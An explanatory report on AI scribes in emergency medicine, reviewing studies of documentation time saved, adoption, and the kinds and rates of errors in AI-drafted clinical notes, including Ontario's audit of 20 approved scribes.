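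An emergency bay often holds more than two people, but evidence on larger groups comes mainly from outside emergency departments. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, which compared six scribes for Canadian primary care, found that extra speakers and side conversations affected both the transcripts and the notes.

### From transcript to draft

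A transcript should reproduce what people said, so anyone with the recording can check it. Drafting a note requires judgment, as O'Kane and colleagues note in their review, because someone or something has to decide what is relevant and what is safe to omit. Drafts leave out much of what was said. Nolan and Burke's consultations averaged 2,226 words, while *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* reports a median of 168 words for drafts in a Melbourne emergency department.

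In most current scribes, an LLM selects what to include and writes the note in one step. It receives the transcript, instructions on the note's sections and style, and sometimes information from the EHR. The resulting note reads smoothly whether or not the LLM selected the right content.

An accurate transcript can therefore still produce a wrong note. Suppose Ruth says, "They put me on a blood thinner last year," and several minutes later, while describing her mornings, adds, "I have that one with my tea." A physician listening to her would understand that she still takes it. A draft that reads "took a blood thinner last year" stays close to her first statement but makes a current medicine look like a past one, so the ibuprofen looks safe.

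Different scribes also select different details. The review by O'Kane and colleagues cites a comparison in which only 35.8% of statements were consistent between scribes working from the same encounter. Some of that variation is harmless, since two good physicians wouldn't write identical notes either, but it means a hospital can't assume one product's test results apply to another.

The Melbourne study shows more clearly where information goes missing, because its researchers had the transcript, draft and final note for each of 248 emergency presentations. Physicians made 872 additions to the drafts. For 722 of them (83%), the information was already in the transcript, so the speech recognition had captured it and the drafting had left it out. The researchers used language-model methods to match the additions with the transcripts, and some matches may be wrong, but a few errors wouldn't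 change the 83% figure very much. NexusMD, which supplied the scribe, is among the authors' affiliations, but a supplier has little reason to exaggerate its own product's omissions.

Order and wording require judgment too. In *AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians*, a survey of 14 physicians who used the same scribe as Stanford, one respondent complained that drafts followed the haphazard order of the conversation. If a parent mentioned a child's pain, then missed school, then a sister's appointment, then another symptom, the draft would keep that sequence. Selection is even harder when a patient has many complicated problems. Some Vanderbilt clinicians stopped using the scribe for these patients because they thought it worked better for a single problem.

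### Sections, edits and signature

Preiksaitis and colleagues explain that Stanford's physicians can embed the four blocks of draft text in the note templates they already use, next to text from other documentation tools. Putting a fact in the wrong block can change its meaning. If Ruth measured her pulse at 110 before calling the ambulance, that reading belongs in the history. If it appeared under "examination", a reader would think it was taken in the department.

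The physician then reads, edits and signs the draft. In Melbourne, physicians added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274. Adding is harder than deleting because the physician has to remember something that isn't on the screen.

Another block in the Stanford note documents that the patient knew about the recording and that a clinician reviewed the text. This is evidence that the physician confirmed a review, but not of how carefully the physician read. The EHR also stores how many characters of each note came from the scribe. Preiksaitis and colleagues counted a visit as a scribe visit if that number was above zero, so a "scribe note" in their study could be one the physician mostly typed.

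### What the microphone misses

Examination findings reach the transcript only if the physician says them aloud. When the physician presses on Ruth's chest to check for pain, listens to her lungs and looks for swelling in her legs, the recording may contain only "deep breath, please". Some Melbourne physicians let the scribe record the history and then dictated the examination. In the survey of 14 emergency physicians, only 3 of the 13 who answered the question found the scribe helpful for documenting examinations.

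The audio recording also doesn't capture gestures. Ruth may nod, shake her head, or put a fist to her breastbone when the physician asks where it hurts. One surveyed physician said nodding, noise, and an elderly patient population made the AI scribe difficult to use. Another preferred human scribes for patients who can't speak or are critically ill, because a person can get the history from the ambulance crew or the nursing home.

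Much of the physician's reasoning happens away from the bedside. After the recording has stopped, the physician reads Ruth's heart tracing at a desk, considers a clot in the lung, rules it out, and phones a cardiologist. Pelletier, Wolski and Rush (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes in the emergency department*, observe that emergency documentation often isn't linear, because decisions change as new information arrives. A draft made from the first conversation can contain only what the physician was willing to tell Ruth at that point, in words chosen for her. One surveyed physician complained that, for this reason, the scribe's account of medical reasoning used expressions such as "bellyache".

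The Melbourne data complicate this explanation. When physicians there added text under "impression", where they record what they think is wrong, the transcript already contained the information in 147 of 154 cases. Dictation may partly explain this, since physicians spoke directly to the scribe in some of the transcripts. Still, the finding suggests that the reasoning missing from a draft has sometimes been spoken aloud, and that better drafting could recover some of it.

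### Interpreters, interruptions and the wrong patient

Interpreters usually speak in the first person, so the person saying "I have chest pain" may be the interpreter speaking for the patient. A system built only for English may drop or garble the patient's own words, leaving the interpreter's version, with any mistakes, as the only record.

Stanford physicians still used scribes in about 17% of visits that needed an interpreter, compared with 19% of those that didn't, based on counts from Preiksaitis and colleagues. The study didn't assess the quality of the notes, so it can't show whether those from interpreted visits were as good. Some scribes handle mixed languages directly. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes a Singapore hospital's own scribe, which labels the speaker and language of each word and supports five languages, although the outpatient visits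 in that study involved only three.

A physician who is interrupted has to choose whether to keep recording. If the recording continues, another patient's potassium level may end up in Ruth's note. If the physician stops and starts a new recording later, the first recording might include a plan to admit Ruth and the second a plan to send her home. If the software combines the recordings into one draft, it has to treat the later plan as replacing the earlier one. If it produces two drafts, the physician has to reconcile them.

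The most serious mix-up can happen without a software error. If the physician walks from Ruth's bed to the next patient's and presses record while Ruth's visit is still open on the phone, the scribe may transcribe and label the conversation perfectly, draft an accurate note, and put it in Ruth's record. It is unclear how often this happens in emergency departments. A simple check could catch some cases by comparing the age, sex and main complaint in the draft with those the triage nurse entered, but it would miss a mix-up between two women in their sixties with chest pain.

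### Adapting a scribe to intensive-care rounds

On intensive-care rounds, physicians, trainees, nurses, pharmacists and respiratory therapists discuss each patient, often in an open area with another team talking nearby. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (Verma, Bains and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an LLM could turn such a discussion into a daily progress note. The rounds were simulated in a real intensive care unit and based on real cases. People checked the transcripts before the LLM received them, so the study tested drafting, not speech recognition in a noisy unit.

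The researchers began with one case and five LLMs, and rewrote the models' instructions three times to reduce errors. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed best, with an accuracy on that case of 57% using the first version of the instructions, 61% using the second, 74% using the third and 69% using the fourth. The researchers then tested the fourth version on the original case and four others, using both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three physicians compared each draft with a list of the clinical facts in the transcript and marked every item as correct, missing, partly right or unsupported.

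Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 69% of the items right and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 80%. The published 95% confidence interval for the 69% figure is 69.3% to 77.9%, which excludes the figure itself. The paper's standard error implies a lower limit of about 60.3%, which suggests a misprint. Omissions were the most common error. With either model, more than half of all errors were in the plan for the patient's care, arguably the part that the next clinician needs most. Both models left out an instruction to continue the painkiller oxycodone. The physicians rated nearly all the errors as having little or no potential for harm.

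Claude 3.7 Sonnet omitted less, but its notes were twice as long, averaging 1,094 words against 535. It also included more unsupported items, 3.9% against 1.3%, though with only five cases that difference could be due to chance. Verma and colleagues link some of these additions to their template, which included a heading for most organ systems to reduce omissions. The models sometimes filled in headings that the conversation hadn't covered. One draft stated that the patient needed no transfusion, though nobody had mentioned transfusion.

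In a few cases a model wrote the correct fact where the transcript was wrong, apparently by inferring it from context. Verma and colleagues treat even these corrections as a possible safety risk because the model didn't flag them. Without a flag, a physician can't tell which facts were inferred and so doesn't know which to check.

These results are preliminary. The five cases included the one used to refine the instructions, the physicians knew which model had written each draft, and their initial agreement on what counted as an error was only moderate. Newer models have since replaced both, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern of errors.

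The most practical finding is about how the team talked. The rise from 61% to 74% came with a version that added a section for orders and medicines, and in the simulations the team finished by reading out the orders it had started and stopped. An emergency physician could do the same at Ruth's bedside by using the last half-minute to state the plan aloud, including the second troponin.

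## Do AI scribes save emergency clinicians time?

Emergency physicians who use an AI scribe probably spend one to two minutes less on each patient's note than they would without any scribe. That estimate comes from US hospitals that measured time in the electronic health record (EHR). Pilots in New Zealand and England have produced much larger estimates of time saved, about 13 minutes per patient, along with a claim that each doctor can see one more patient per shift. The pilots seem to have measured time differently. In nearly all of this research, physicians chose whether to use the scribe and for which patients.

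### Stanford's early adopters

Stanford's emergency department has produced two studies of DAX Copilot. The first, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Adoption and Documentation Time in the Emergency Department* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026), covers eight months of early use, from February to October 2025. Physicians used the scribe in 976 of 8,740 eligible visits (11.2%). Only 35 of the 92 physicians tried it, and nine of them accounted for 70.5% of the scribe visits.

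The researchers measured time with the EHR's audit log, which records what each user does and for how long. Physicians spent a median of 2 minutes 45 seconds on documentation during the shift when they used the scribe, 28% less than the 3 minutes 50 seconds they spent when they didn't. Their total time in the EHR was also shorter with the scribe, at 8 minutes 39 seconds compared with 10 minutes 21 seconds.

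These are raw medians from two different groups of visits. Pelletier and colleagues point out in their critique that only 6.8% of the scribe visits were at triage level 2, compared with 14.8% of the others. Comparing patients at the same triage level doesn't solve the problem, because a level 3 patient who sits in a chair and goes home needs a shorter note than one who is admitted to a ward.

The physicians also differed. Kopel, in *Ambient AI Scribe in the ED*, raises the possibility that the heaviest users were already quick at documentation. Pelletier and colleagues have noticed a similar pattern at their own hospital, where early adopters accept more variation in wording and physicians who prefer conventional notes tend to write longer ones. Nine people accounted for most of the scribe visits, so some of the 65 seconds may reflect how they work.

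### The second Stanford study

The second study, by Preiksaitis and colleagues, uses the kind of statistical model that Pelletier and colleagues wanted, one that allows for differences between physicians and between patients. It is the study of 10,344 visits from earlier sections, and it covers 100 physicians and runs to March 2026. It doesn't independently confirm the first study, because the first study's eight months fall inside the same period. It also has only 1,604 more visits despite running five months longer, which suggests that the two studies selected visits by somewhat different rules. That difference could explain some of the apparent rise in use from 11.2% to 18.2%.

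The researchers used a mixed-effects model, which in outline looks like this:

documentation time = physician's own baseline + effects of patient and care area + effect of scribe + unexplained variation

The physician's baseline matters because differences between physicians accounted for 39% of the variation in documentation time. Suppose one physician usually spends two minutes on a note and often uses the scribe, while a colleague spends five and never uses it. In a simple comparison, the three-minute gap would look like an effect of the scribe. The model gives each physician a separate baseline, so the estimate depends mainly on how the first physician's visits with the scribe compare with their visits without it. The model also adjusts for the patient's age, number of diagnoses, triage level and treatment area within the department.

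After these adjustments, physicians who used the scribe spent 72.6 seconds less per visit on documentation during the shift than when they did not use it (95% confidence interval 63.8 to 81.4). For a level 4 patient in a main department bed, the model predicts a fall from about 260 seconds to 187. The unadjusted difference in means was 81 seconds, so the adjustments reduced it by only about a tenth. Frequent and occasional users saved similar amounts of time per visit. Savings varied more by care area, from about 110 seconds in video visits to 69 in main beds and less in the triage and lobby area, where conversations are short.

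Physicians also spent 9.1 seconds more per visit on documentation after their shifts. Their total EHR time fell by 56.6 seconds, less than the time saved on documentation alone. Some of the work therefore seems to have moved elsewhere, and Preiksaitis and colleagues suggest that physicians may leave final edits until after the shift.

#### Did physicians choose the easier patients?

The model can adjust only for what the researchers put into it. Ruth's age and triage level don't show whether she gives a clear account of her chest pain. If a physician uses the scribe when he expects a patient to be straightforward, the note would have been quick to write even without it.

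Preiksaitis and colleagues looked for this kind of selection in several ways, including by checking four EHR activities that a scribe shouldn't affect, including time spent entering orders. If the patients seen with a scribe were easier, physicians should have spent less time on their orders too, and they mostly didn't. This is fairly good evidence against selection, but it would miss some cases, such as a patient with a long, complicated psychiatric history who may need a difficult note but very few tests.

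The researchers also shuffled the "scribe" labels at random among each physician's own visits and reran the model 200 times. The average effect was a saving of 0.8 seconds. This test can't detect whether physicians used the scribe selectively for easy patients, though the researchers present it as evidence against confounding. Shuffling the labels removes any link between the scribe and easy patients along with any real effect of the scribe, so the result would be near zero whether or not use was selective. The test does make it unlikely that chance or a fault in the model produced the 73 seconds.

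Other statistical methods gave similar results, and also adjusting for sex, race, ethnicity, language and the need for an interpreter changed the estimate only slightly, to 71.7 seconds. Preiksaitis and colleagues still call the result an association, which seems right because, as they acknowledge, physicians may have chosen patients in ways the study couldn't measure.

The audit log is also incomplete. It stops counting after five seconds without activity, and Pelletier and colleagues question whether 15 seconds spent thinking about how to word a note should be left out of documentation time. This rule may make scribes appear to save more time than they do, because typing keeps the clock running while silently reading a draft may not. Physicians can also edit DAX drafts in a web portal, which the EHR log may miss. The log also can't measure the time spent explaining the recording to a patient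 and getting consent. One physician in *AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians* gave this as a reason the scribe often took more time than it saved.

#### Where "24 minutes a shift" comes from

Preiksaitis and colleagues estimate that the scribe saves about 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift. They multiply the 72.6 seconds saved per visit by 20 visits, which assumes that the physician sees 20 patients and uses the scribe for every one. At the study's average rate of use, the saving would be about four minutes.

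| Scribe visits in a 20-patient shift | Less documentation during the shift | Less total EHR time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 10 | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 3.6 (the study's average) | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |

Even the top row is uncertain for a physician who uses the scribe in every visit. The 72.6 seconds comes from visits in which physicians thought the scribe was worth using, and nobody knows how much time the scribe would save in the others.

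### Human scribes save more

Some US emergency departments employ human scribes, who accompany the physician and write the note. Mass General Brigham's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* summarises a comparison of more than 198,000 visits at four sites. Physicians used an AI scribe in 4.3% of the visits, a human scribe in 8%, and neither in the rest. AI scribes reduced median documentation time by about 1.6 minutes per note, and human scribes reduced it by about 3.3 minutes. The reductions were larger at academic centres than at community hospitals.

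In *AI-Assisted Documentation in Emergency Medicine*, Ziccarello and Peterson (2026) report 95% confidence intervals for time saved of 0.3 to 2.9 minutes with AI scribes and 2.3 to 4.3 minutes with human scribes. The saving from AI could therefore be anywhere from about 20 seconds to nearly three minutes. Physicians also chose their own method in this study, and only 38 contributed AI scribe visits, so the large total number of visits doesn't rule out bias from selective use.

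Neither kind of scribe increased hourly productivity. The study measured this in work relative value units, a US billing measure that gives more credit for services that take more effort. The result makes sense if writing notes isn't what delays patients. A physician who finishes Ruth's note two minutes early may welcome the extra time but still has to wait for her second troponin result, and the next patient may be waiting for a bed or a nurse.

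In a smaller study at the Mayo Clinic, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Scribes in the Emergency Department*, Morey, Jones and colleagues (2026) assigned five physicians, all early adopters, to an AI or human scribe over 710 visits. The physicians spent 4.3 minutes per adult patient in the notes section of the EHR with the AI scribe, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. For children, the figures were 3.5 and 1.6 minutes. The physicians also had to write more of the notes themselves with the AI scribe, contributing about 60% of the characters in adult notes, compared with 31% with a human scribe.

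The pilot lasted only two months, and its five participants were enthusiasts who may not be typical. It also had no group of physicians working without a scribe, so it can't show whether the AI saved time compared with ordinary typing. Its results do agree with Mass General Brigham's that human scribes save more time than AI scribes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, cites an earlier study of two academic emergency departments in which a human scribe programme cut documentation time by 36%. But human scribes cost more, and an AI scribe that saves half as much time could still be the better purchase for a department that can't afford them.

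The studies disagree about note length. At Stanford, AI-assisted notes were 690 characters shorter than other notes after adjustment. Mass General Brigham found them longer than notes written without a scribe, and Morey and colleagues found them about as long as notes from human scribes. Character counts don't show whether a shorter note has lost padding or clinical detail.

#### Estimates made without timing real work

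The Melbourne study, *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, reports a time saving of 35% to 41%, but its researchers calculated this from typing and reading speeds. They estimated that an average typist would need 17.4 hours to type all 248 final notes from scratch and 10.3 hours with the AI scribe, including the time to generate the drafts, read them at an ordinary adult's reading speed and type the changes. The estimated saving is about 1.7 minutes per note, or 1.2 minutes for a fast typist.

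The calculation assumes that physicians without a scribe type every word, with no templates or dictation, and that checking a draft takes no longer than reading ordinary prose. Uptake was modest even with the supplier's representative on site for the first week. Nine of 40 consultants and 11 of 23 trainees used the scribe in the next four weeks.

Ziccarello and Peterson review a simulation that timed 16 physicians working with scripted patients. The physicians took an average of 2 minutes 5 seconds to dictate a note and 1 minute 15 seconds to edit one the AI had written. A 50-second saving under controlled conditions makes a 13-minute saving on a real shift harder to believe, unless the note took far longer to write without the AI.

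### New Zealand's extra patient per shift

*1250 ED clinicians nationwide using AI-powered scribe* (McBeth, 2026) reports that the AI scribe Heidi is now live in every emergency department in New Zealand's public system and that 1,250 clinicians use it. Health New Zealand, the national health service, is also arranging more than 1,000 further licences, mostly for mental health teams.

The health minister, Simeon Brown, justified the rollout in October 2025 by saying that doctors with the scribe could see an average of one more patient per shift. McBeth traces this to a pilot at Hawke's Bay Hospital in which 10 clinicians used Heidi for two months, though RNZ's *AI scribe tool rolled out to emergency departments* (2025) puts the number at eight. Neither article describes a comparison group. The number of patients a doctor sees depends on how many arrive, how ill they are and how many colleagues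 are working, all of which can change over two months.

The company's own figures show larger savings. Geekzone's *Heidi AI Scribe to Be Rolled Out Across New Zealand's Emergency Departments* reports that the pilot cut documentation from around 17 minutes per patient to just over four, and after-shift administrative work by up to 81%. Stanford's physicians couldn't have saved 13 minutes, because their median without the scribe was only about three and a half. The pilot may have counted time that an audit log excludes, such as pauses and interruptions. Notes at Hawke's Bay may also have taken much longer before the scribe was introduced, and McBeth mentions that nurses there used to write theirs by hand.

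Seeing one more patient per shift is possible, but only if every minute saved goes to that patient. A physician who sees 20 patients in eight hours has an average of 24 minutes for each, the same amount Stanford's physicians would save per shift if they used the scribe every time. Mass General Brigham found no such gain in a far larger sample. The two pilot claims are also hard to reconcile, because a clinician who saved 13 minutes on each of ten patients would have more than two hours free, which should allow more than one extra patient.

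McBeth also reports a later survey of emergency staff at Middlemore Hospital in Auckland. After a month of use, 80% of those surveyed said the scribe improved productivity or efficiency, and 84% said it improved their experience and well-being during a shift. The survey measured staff opinion and didn't test the claim about extra patients. McBeth's article mentions no independent evaluation. Angela Ballantyne, a professor of bioethics at the University of Otago, had called for one in November 2025. She told RNZ that a new drug would have had to pass set stages of testing first, and she urged the government to monitor the rollout and publish its findings.

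Kate Allan, an emergency doctor who chairs the New Zealand faculty of the emergency medicine college, described a different benefit to RNZ. When she has to leave one patient suddenly for another, the scribe keeps the first patient's details. She also uses the time it frees to write fuller notes. A time study would not measure the benefit of keeping those details, and it would show a smaller saving because of the fuller notes.

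A pilot in Leeds, England, produced a figure much like New Zealand's. Healthcare Today's *Emergency clinicians in Leeds benefit from AI note-taking tool* (2026) reports that over three months, a scribe called TORTUS cut documentation time by 61% and saved an average of 13 minutes per consultation, which implies a fall from about 21 minutes to eight. The article doesn't give the number of clinicians or consultations, or explain how the hospital measured the time. The pilot took place in the ambulatory area, where patients are generally well enough to sit and talk, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the department. The hospital now plans a harder test, extending the scribe to emergency nurses and to consultations with children and more seriously ill patients.

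### What outpatient trials suggest

No randomised trial has yet tested AI scribes in an emergency department, according to Pelletier and colleagues. The evidence from outpatient clinics is better. HealthDay's *AI-Based Ambient Scribes May Reduce Physician Documentation Time, Burnout* (2025) describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or their usual methods. Lobentanzer's *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that Nabla reduced time in notes by 9.5% compared with usual care, and DAX by 1.7%. The 95% confidence interval for DAX ran from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase, so it may have made no difference.

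DAX is also the scribe used at Stanford, where the saving was 28%. Much of the gap between the two studies could come from what they compared. The trial counted all visits of physicians who had been given a scribe, although they used it in only about a third of those visits and roughly 15% of the physicians never used it. The Stanford study compared visits in which physicians chose to use the scribe with visits in which they didn't. If the scribe saves 28% in 18.2% of visits and nothing in the others, the saving across all visits is about 5%, which is within the trial's interval for DAX. A hospital deciding whether to buy licences needs the figure for all visits.

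A larger study in *JAMA* followed clinicians at five academic centres, more than 1,800 of whom adopted a scribe. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) explains that the study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among adopters with the change among other clinicians over the same period. HIT Consultant reports that adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time. Their time in the EHR outside working hours didn't change significantly.

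Adopters in that study also saw 0.49 more patients a week (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.81), according to Sossong and colleagues. An emergency doctor who saw one more patient on each of four weekly shifts would gain about eight times as many. Clinics and emergency departments differ too much for this to disprove New Zealand's claim, but a claim that large needs evidence from more than 10 clinicians.

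### Burnout and the feeling of saving time

AI scribes may make work feel easier without making it much shorter. In the UCLA trial, physicians with DAX saved no significant time, but Sossong and colleagues report that they scored better on well-being than the control group and found their work less demanding. This may be because they could listen to patients without composing the note at the same time, or because they knew they had a new tool and were optimistic about it. *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes* (2025), a three-month pilot with 48 Stanford physicians, found large drops in burnout and task load among the 38 with paired surveys, but those results come from comparing the same physicians over time, without a control group.

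Physicians are poor judges of how much time they save. Lobentanzer cites a study of 252 physicians in which 86.5% thought their documentation time had fallen, but those physicians were no more likely than the others to have saved time by objective measures. The study also found that most of the measured savings went to physicians who had been slow at documentation. If physicians who write long notes are also the most reluctant to adopt a scribe, as Pelletier and colleagues suspect, those who could save the most time may be the ones not using it.

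Most evidence on workload in emergency departments is self-reported in this way. In the survey of 14 emergency physicians, 10 said the scribe made documentation more efficient and nine said it reduced their work after shifts, whereas Stanford's log showed a slight increase in after-shift work. McBeth reports that staff at Hawke's Bay rated their burnout at an average of six out of 10 before the scribe was introduced and three afterwards, but these figures combine emergency and outpatient staff.

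In a crossover trial by Webb, Chu and Turer, emergency physicians used the AI scribes DAX and Abridge for three weeks each, and 18 of the 20 completed both periods. Physicians rated DAX higher for reducing workload and for satisfaction. But the order in which they tried the tools strongly affected their ratings, and after the researchers adjusted for this, neither tool was clearly preferred. The trial did not include a period without a scribe or measure time directly.

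Pelletier and colleagues consider evidence about clinicians' working lives more important than a minute saved per visit. They note that in some outpatient settings, saving as little as an hour and a half of documentation a week was associated with large reductions in burnout. A Stanford physician working four shifts a week would save that much by using the scribe for all 20 patients on each shift, but would save about 18 minutes a week at the average rate of use.

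## What do AI-written notes get wrong, and how often?

AI-written notes omit information more often than they fabricate it. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, an evaluation from outpatient clinics, physicians found omissions in 18% of draft notes and fabrications in 11.5%, and judged most errors to be mild. Studies in emergency departments have mostly scored overall note quality without counting separate errors, so nearly all the rates below come from clinics or simulated visits. The rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things.

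### Seven kinds of error

The examples in this table are invented, but each could have come from Ruth's visit.

| Error | Example | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The note says "no recent surgery or long flights", but nobody asked | A clot in the lung looks less likely than it is |
| Omission | Her blood thinner is missing | Ibuprofen looks safe |
| Wrong drug or dose | She takes Lasix, which removes excess fluid, but the note lists Losec, which reduces stomach acid | The next physician may not give her a medicine she needs |
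| Lost negation | "Has not fainted" becomes "has fainted" | She may stay overnight for monitoring |
| Wrong speaker | Her son mentions his heart stent, and the note says it is hers | She may have extra heart tests |
| Wrong patient | A nurse interrupts to ask about the man in the next bed, and the answer, "he can go home now", ends up in Ruth's plan | She could leave before her second troponin test |
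| Tentative idea recorded as a diagnosis | The physician wonders aloud about a clot in the lung, and the note lists one | She could get treatment for a clot she doesn't have |

All seven errors could change treatment. The missing blood thinner and the misplaced discharge plan could hurt Ruth the same evening, while the errors about the stent and the fainting would more likely lead to some tests and a night in hospital. The danger depends less on the type of error than on the fact it affects. Leaving Ruth's morning tea out of the note would be harmless, although it is an omission just like the missing blood thinner.

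Plausible errors are harder to notice than absurd ones. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) describes mistakes made by an AI scribe built into the EHR at an Amsterdam cardiology clinic. The scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", and the heart medicine nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. A cardiologist would probably spot either one immediately. Another draft advised the patient to continue chemotherapy, which would look normal in many real notes, but the patient had only described a history of cancer.

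Clinicians quoted in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) reported more mundane problems, including mixed-up names, the wrong gender, and sentences attributed to the wrong person when several people attended a visit. They also reported inconsistent tenses. Putting a current medicine, such as Ruth's blood thinner, in the past tense could suggest that the patient no longer takes it.

*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) separates omitted facts that were in the recording from those that nobody said aloud, such as how steadily a patient walks. Most of what Melbourne's emergency physicians added to their drafts had been in the recording, so better drafting could fix those omissions.

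### What Ontario's auditor found

The Canadian province of Ontario tested 20 scribes before approving them, and all 20 made mistakes. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, ran the test while drawing up a list of scribes for doctors and other health workers to buy. It gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated conversations between a health professional and a patient, and the bidders sent back the notes their software produced. Medical professionals from Ontario Health and from OntarioMD, a subsidiary of the Ontario Medical Association, judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

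The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published in May, reviewed the evaluators' comments on the 20 vendors that won approval:

- Nine scribes fabricated content. Some added steps to the treatment plan that nobody had mentioned, such as blood tests or a referral for therapy. Other notes said that there were "no masses found" or that the patient had anxiety, though neither recording covered these subjects.
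- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two conversations, and six of them did so in both.

These figures count products, so they don't give the chance that any one note is wrong. Each of the 20 products generated two notes. If 17 products missed mental-health details at least once and six missed them twice, 23 of the 40 notes (58%) had that problem. The audit doesn't give enough detail to do the same calculation for wrong drugs. Because every vendor used the same recordings, one unclear drug name could account for all 12 failures. Two conversations can show that a problem is common across products, but they are too few to estimate how often a physician would encounter it.

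The procedure may also have made the scribes look better than they were. Vendors generated the notes on their own premises, with no live demonstration. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but nothing stopped them from running a recording several times and sending in the best result.

Accuracy had little influence on which vendors won approval. It was worth 20 of the 530 points, or about 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, or 30%. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Supply Ontario required a total of 371 points but set no minimum for any single criterion, so a vendor with zero for accuracy could still have scored up to 510 and passed.

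Supply Ontario disagreed with the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight in future, but it agreed to set minimum scores and said it would consider live demonstrations. The minister responsible for procurement, Stephen Crawford, stressed that the errors had come up in testing, not in real use, and that doctors make the final decisions, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments 'hallucinated' in testing*. His first point is correct but not very reassuring, since the test was meant to find such errors before approval and the province approved these 20 products anyway. His second point depends on whether doctors notice the errors.

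#### How old were the tested versions?

Critics objected that the audit described outdated software. Will Falk, a consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), said that "2024-era scribes" were known to fabricate content and that newer generations were better. He also argued that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes.

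Accounts of the test dates conflict. The same article says the tests took place before the 20 scribes were recommended in 2024. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), which summarises a meeting where the auditor general presented her findings, says the testing came after the procurement and applies the findings to tools in use "through summer 2025". The audit gives no date for the tests but clearly places them within the bidding process.

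The evaluators must have judged the notes before late April 2025, probably in the preceding months, and the 2024 approval date looks like a mistake. OntarioMD's slides from 22 January 2025, in the Alliance for Healthier Communities' *Sustainable Implementation of AI Scribes in Ontario* (2025), describe a procurement still under way, with a list of vendors planned for March. Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123* gives 27 April 2025 as the date the arrangement took effect.

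Falk's label "2024-era" is roughly accurate. The software was at least a year old when the audit came out. Current versions may well do better, but the audit contains no evidence that they do, and Supply Ontario (2026) aimed its January 2026 refresh of the list at new vendors rather than the 20 it had already approved.

The results also have limited relevance to the emergency departments discussed so far. OntarioMD helped design the list around the needs of primary care. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe Vendor of Record (VOR) program created for Ontario doctors* (2025) lists 20 vendors, none of which supplies DAX Copilot, Abridge, Heidi or TORTUS. Heidi has since been added to the program's list.

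### Are notes written by people any better?

Physicians and human scribes make mistakes too, so an error rate for AI notes means little without a comparison. The most direct evidence from emergency departments comes from the Mayo Clinic pilot by Morey and colleagues, in which five physicians worked with an AI scribe or a human one. Two other physicians scored the quality of the notes without knowing which kind of scribe had produced them. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that the scores were similar for adult patients but lower with the AI scribe for children. One possible explanation is that a parent often answers for a child, which could make speaker labelling harder.

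Physicians with the AI scribe wrote about twice as large a share of the adult notes themselves as physicians with a human scribe did. Some of the notes' quality was therefore the physicians' own work, so the similar scores for adults don't show that the AI's drafts were as good as a human scribe's.

The crossover trial by Webb and colleagues compared two AI scribes, DAX and Abridge, in emergency care. Raters scored the notes for qualities such as accuracy, completeness, organisation and usefulness, using a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). DAX scored 39 and Abridge 36.5, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.011).

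The meaning of such a difference is less clear, because two people's PDQI-9 scores for the same emergency notes can be almost unrelated. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three scribes in use, cites work by Walker and colleagues in which two people rated each of 220 emergency notes, some written with human scribes. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.07, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together and 0 that they were unrelated. The score depended more on the rater than on the note. Random disagreement tends to hide real differences, so a finding that two kinds of note are "similar" should be trusted less than a finding that they differ.

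#### Comparisons from outside emergency care

*One note in three* describes a study by Reddy and colleagues as the largest so far to compare notes on the same cases. Eleven AI scribes and 18 people wrote notes on the same five standardised primary-care visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. RT, a respiratory-care magazine, reports that the AI notes scored lower than the human ones in all ten areas of quality, including accuracy, usefulness and organisation.

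This design is fairer than most because everyone worked from the same recordings. It may still overstate how well people write notes in practice, because the people in the study only had to listen and write. An emergency physician writes notes while looking after several patients, often hours after seeing them. The study shows that people can write better notes than these products, but it doesn't show whether a tired physician does so at the end of a shift.

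The gap was smaller in a comparison by Palm and colleagues that *One note in three* also cites. Raters found fabrications in 31% of a supplier's AI notes and in 20% of notes that physicians wrote about the same encounters. The supplier's staff co-wrote the study, and the raters answered a single yes-or-no question about each note. *One note in three* reasonably suggests that the rate for physicians' notes reflects on the raters' standard as well as the software. For instance, a rater might count a cautious inference as a fabrication.

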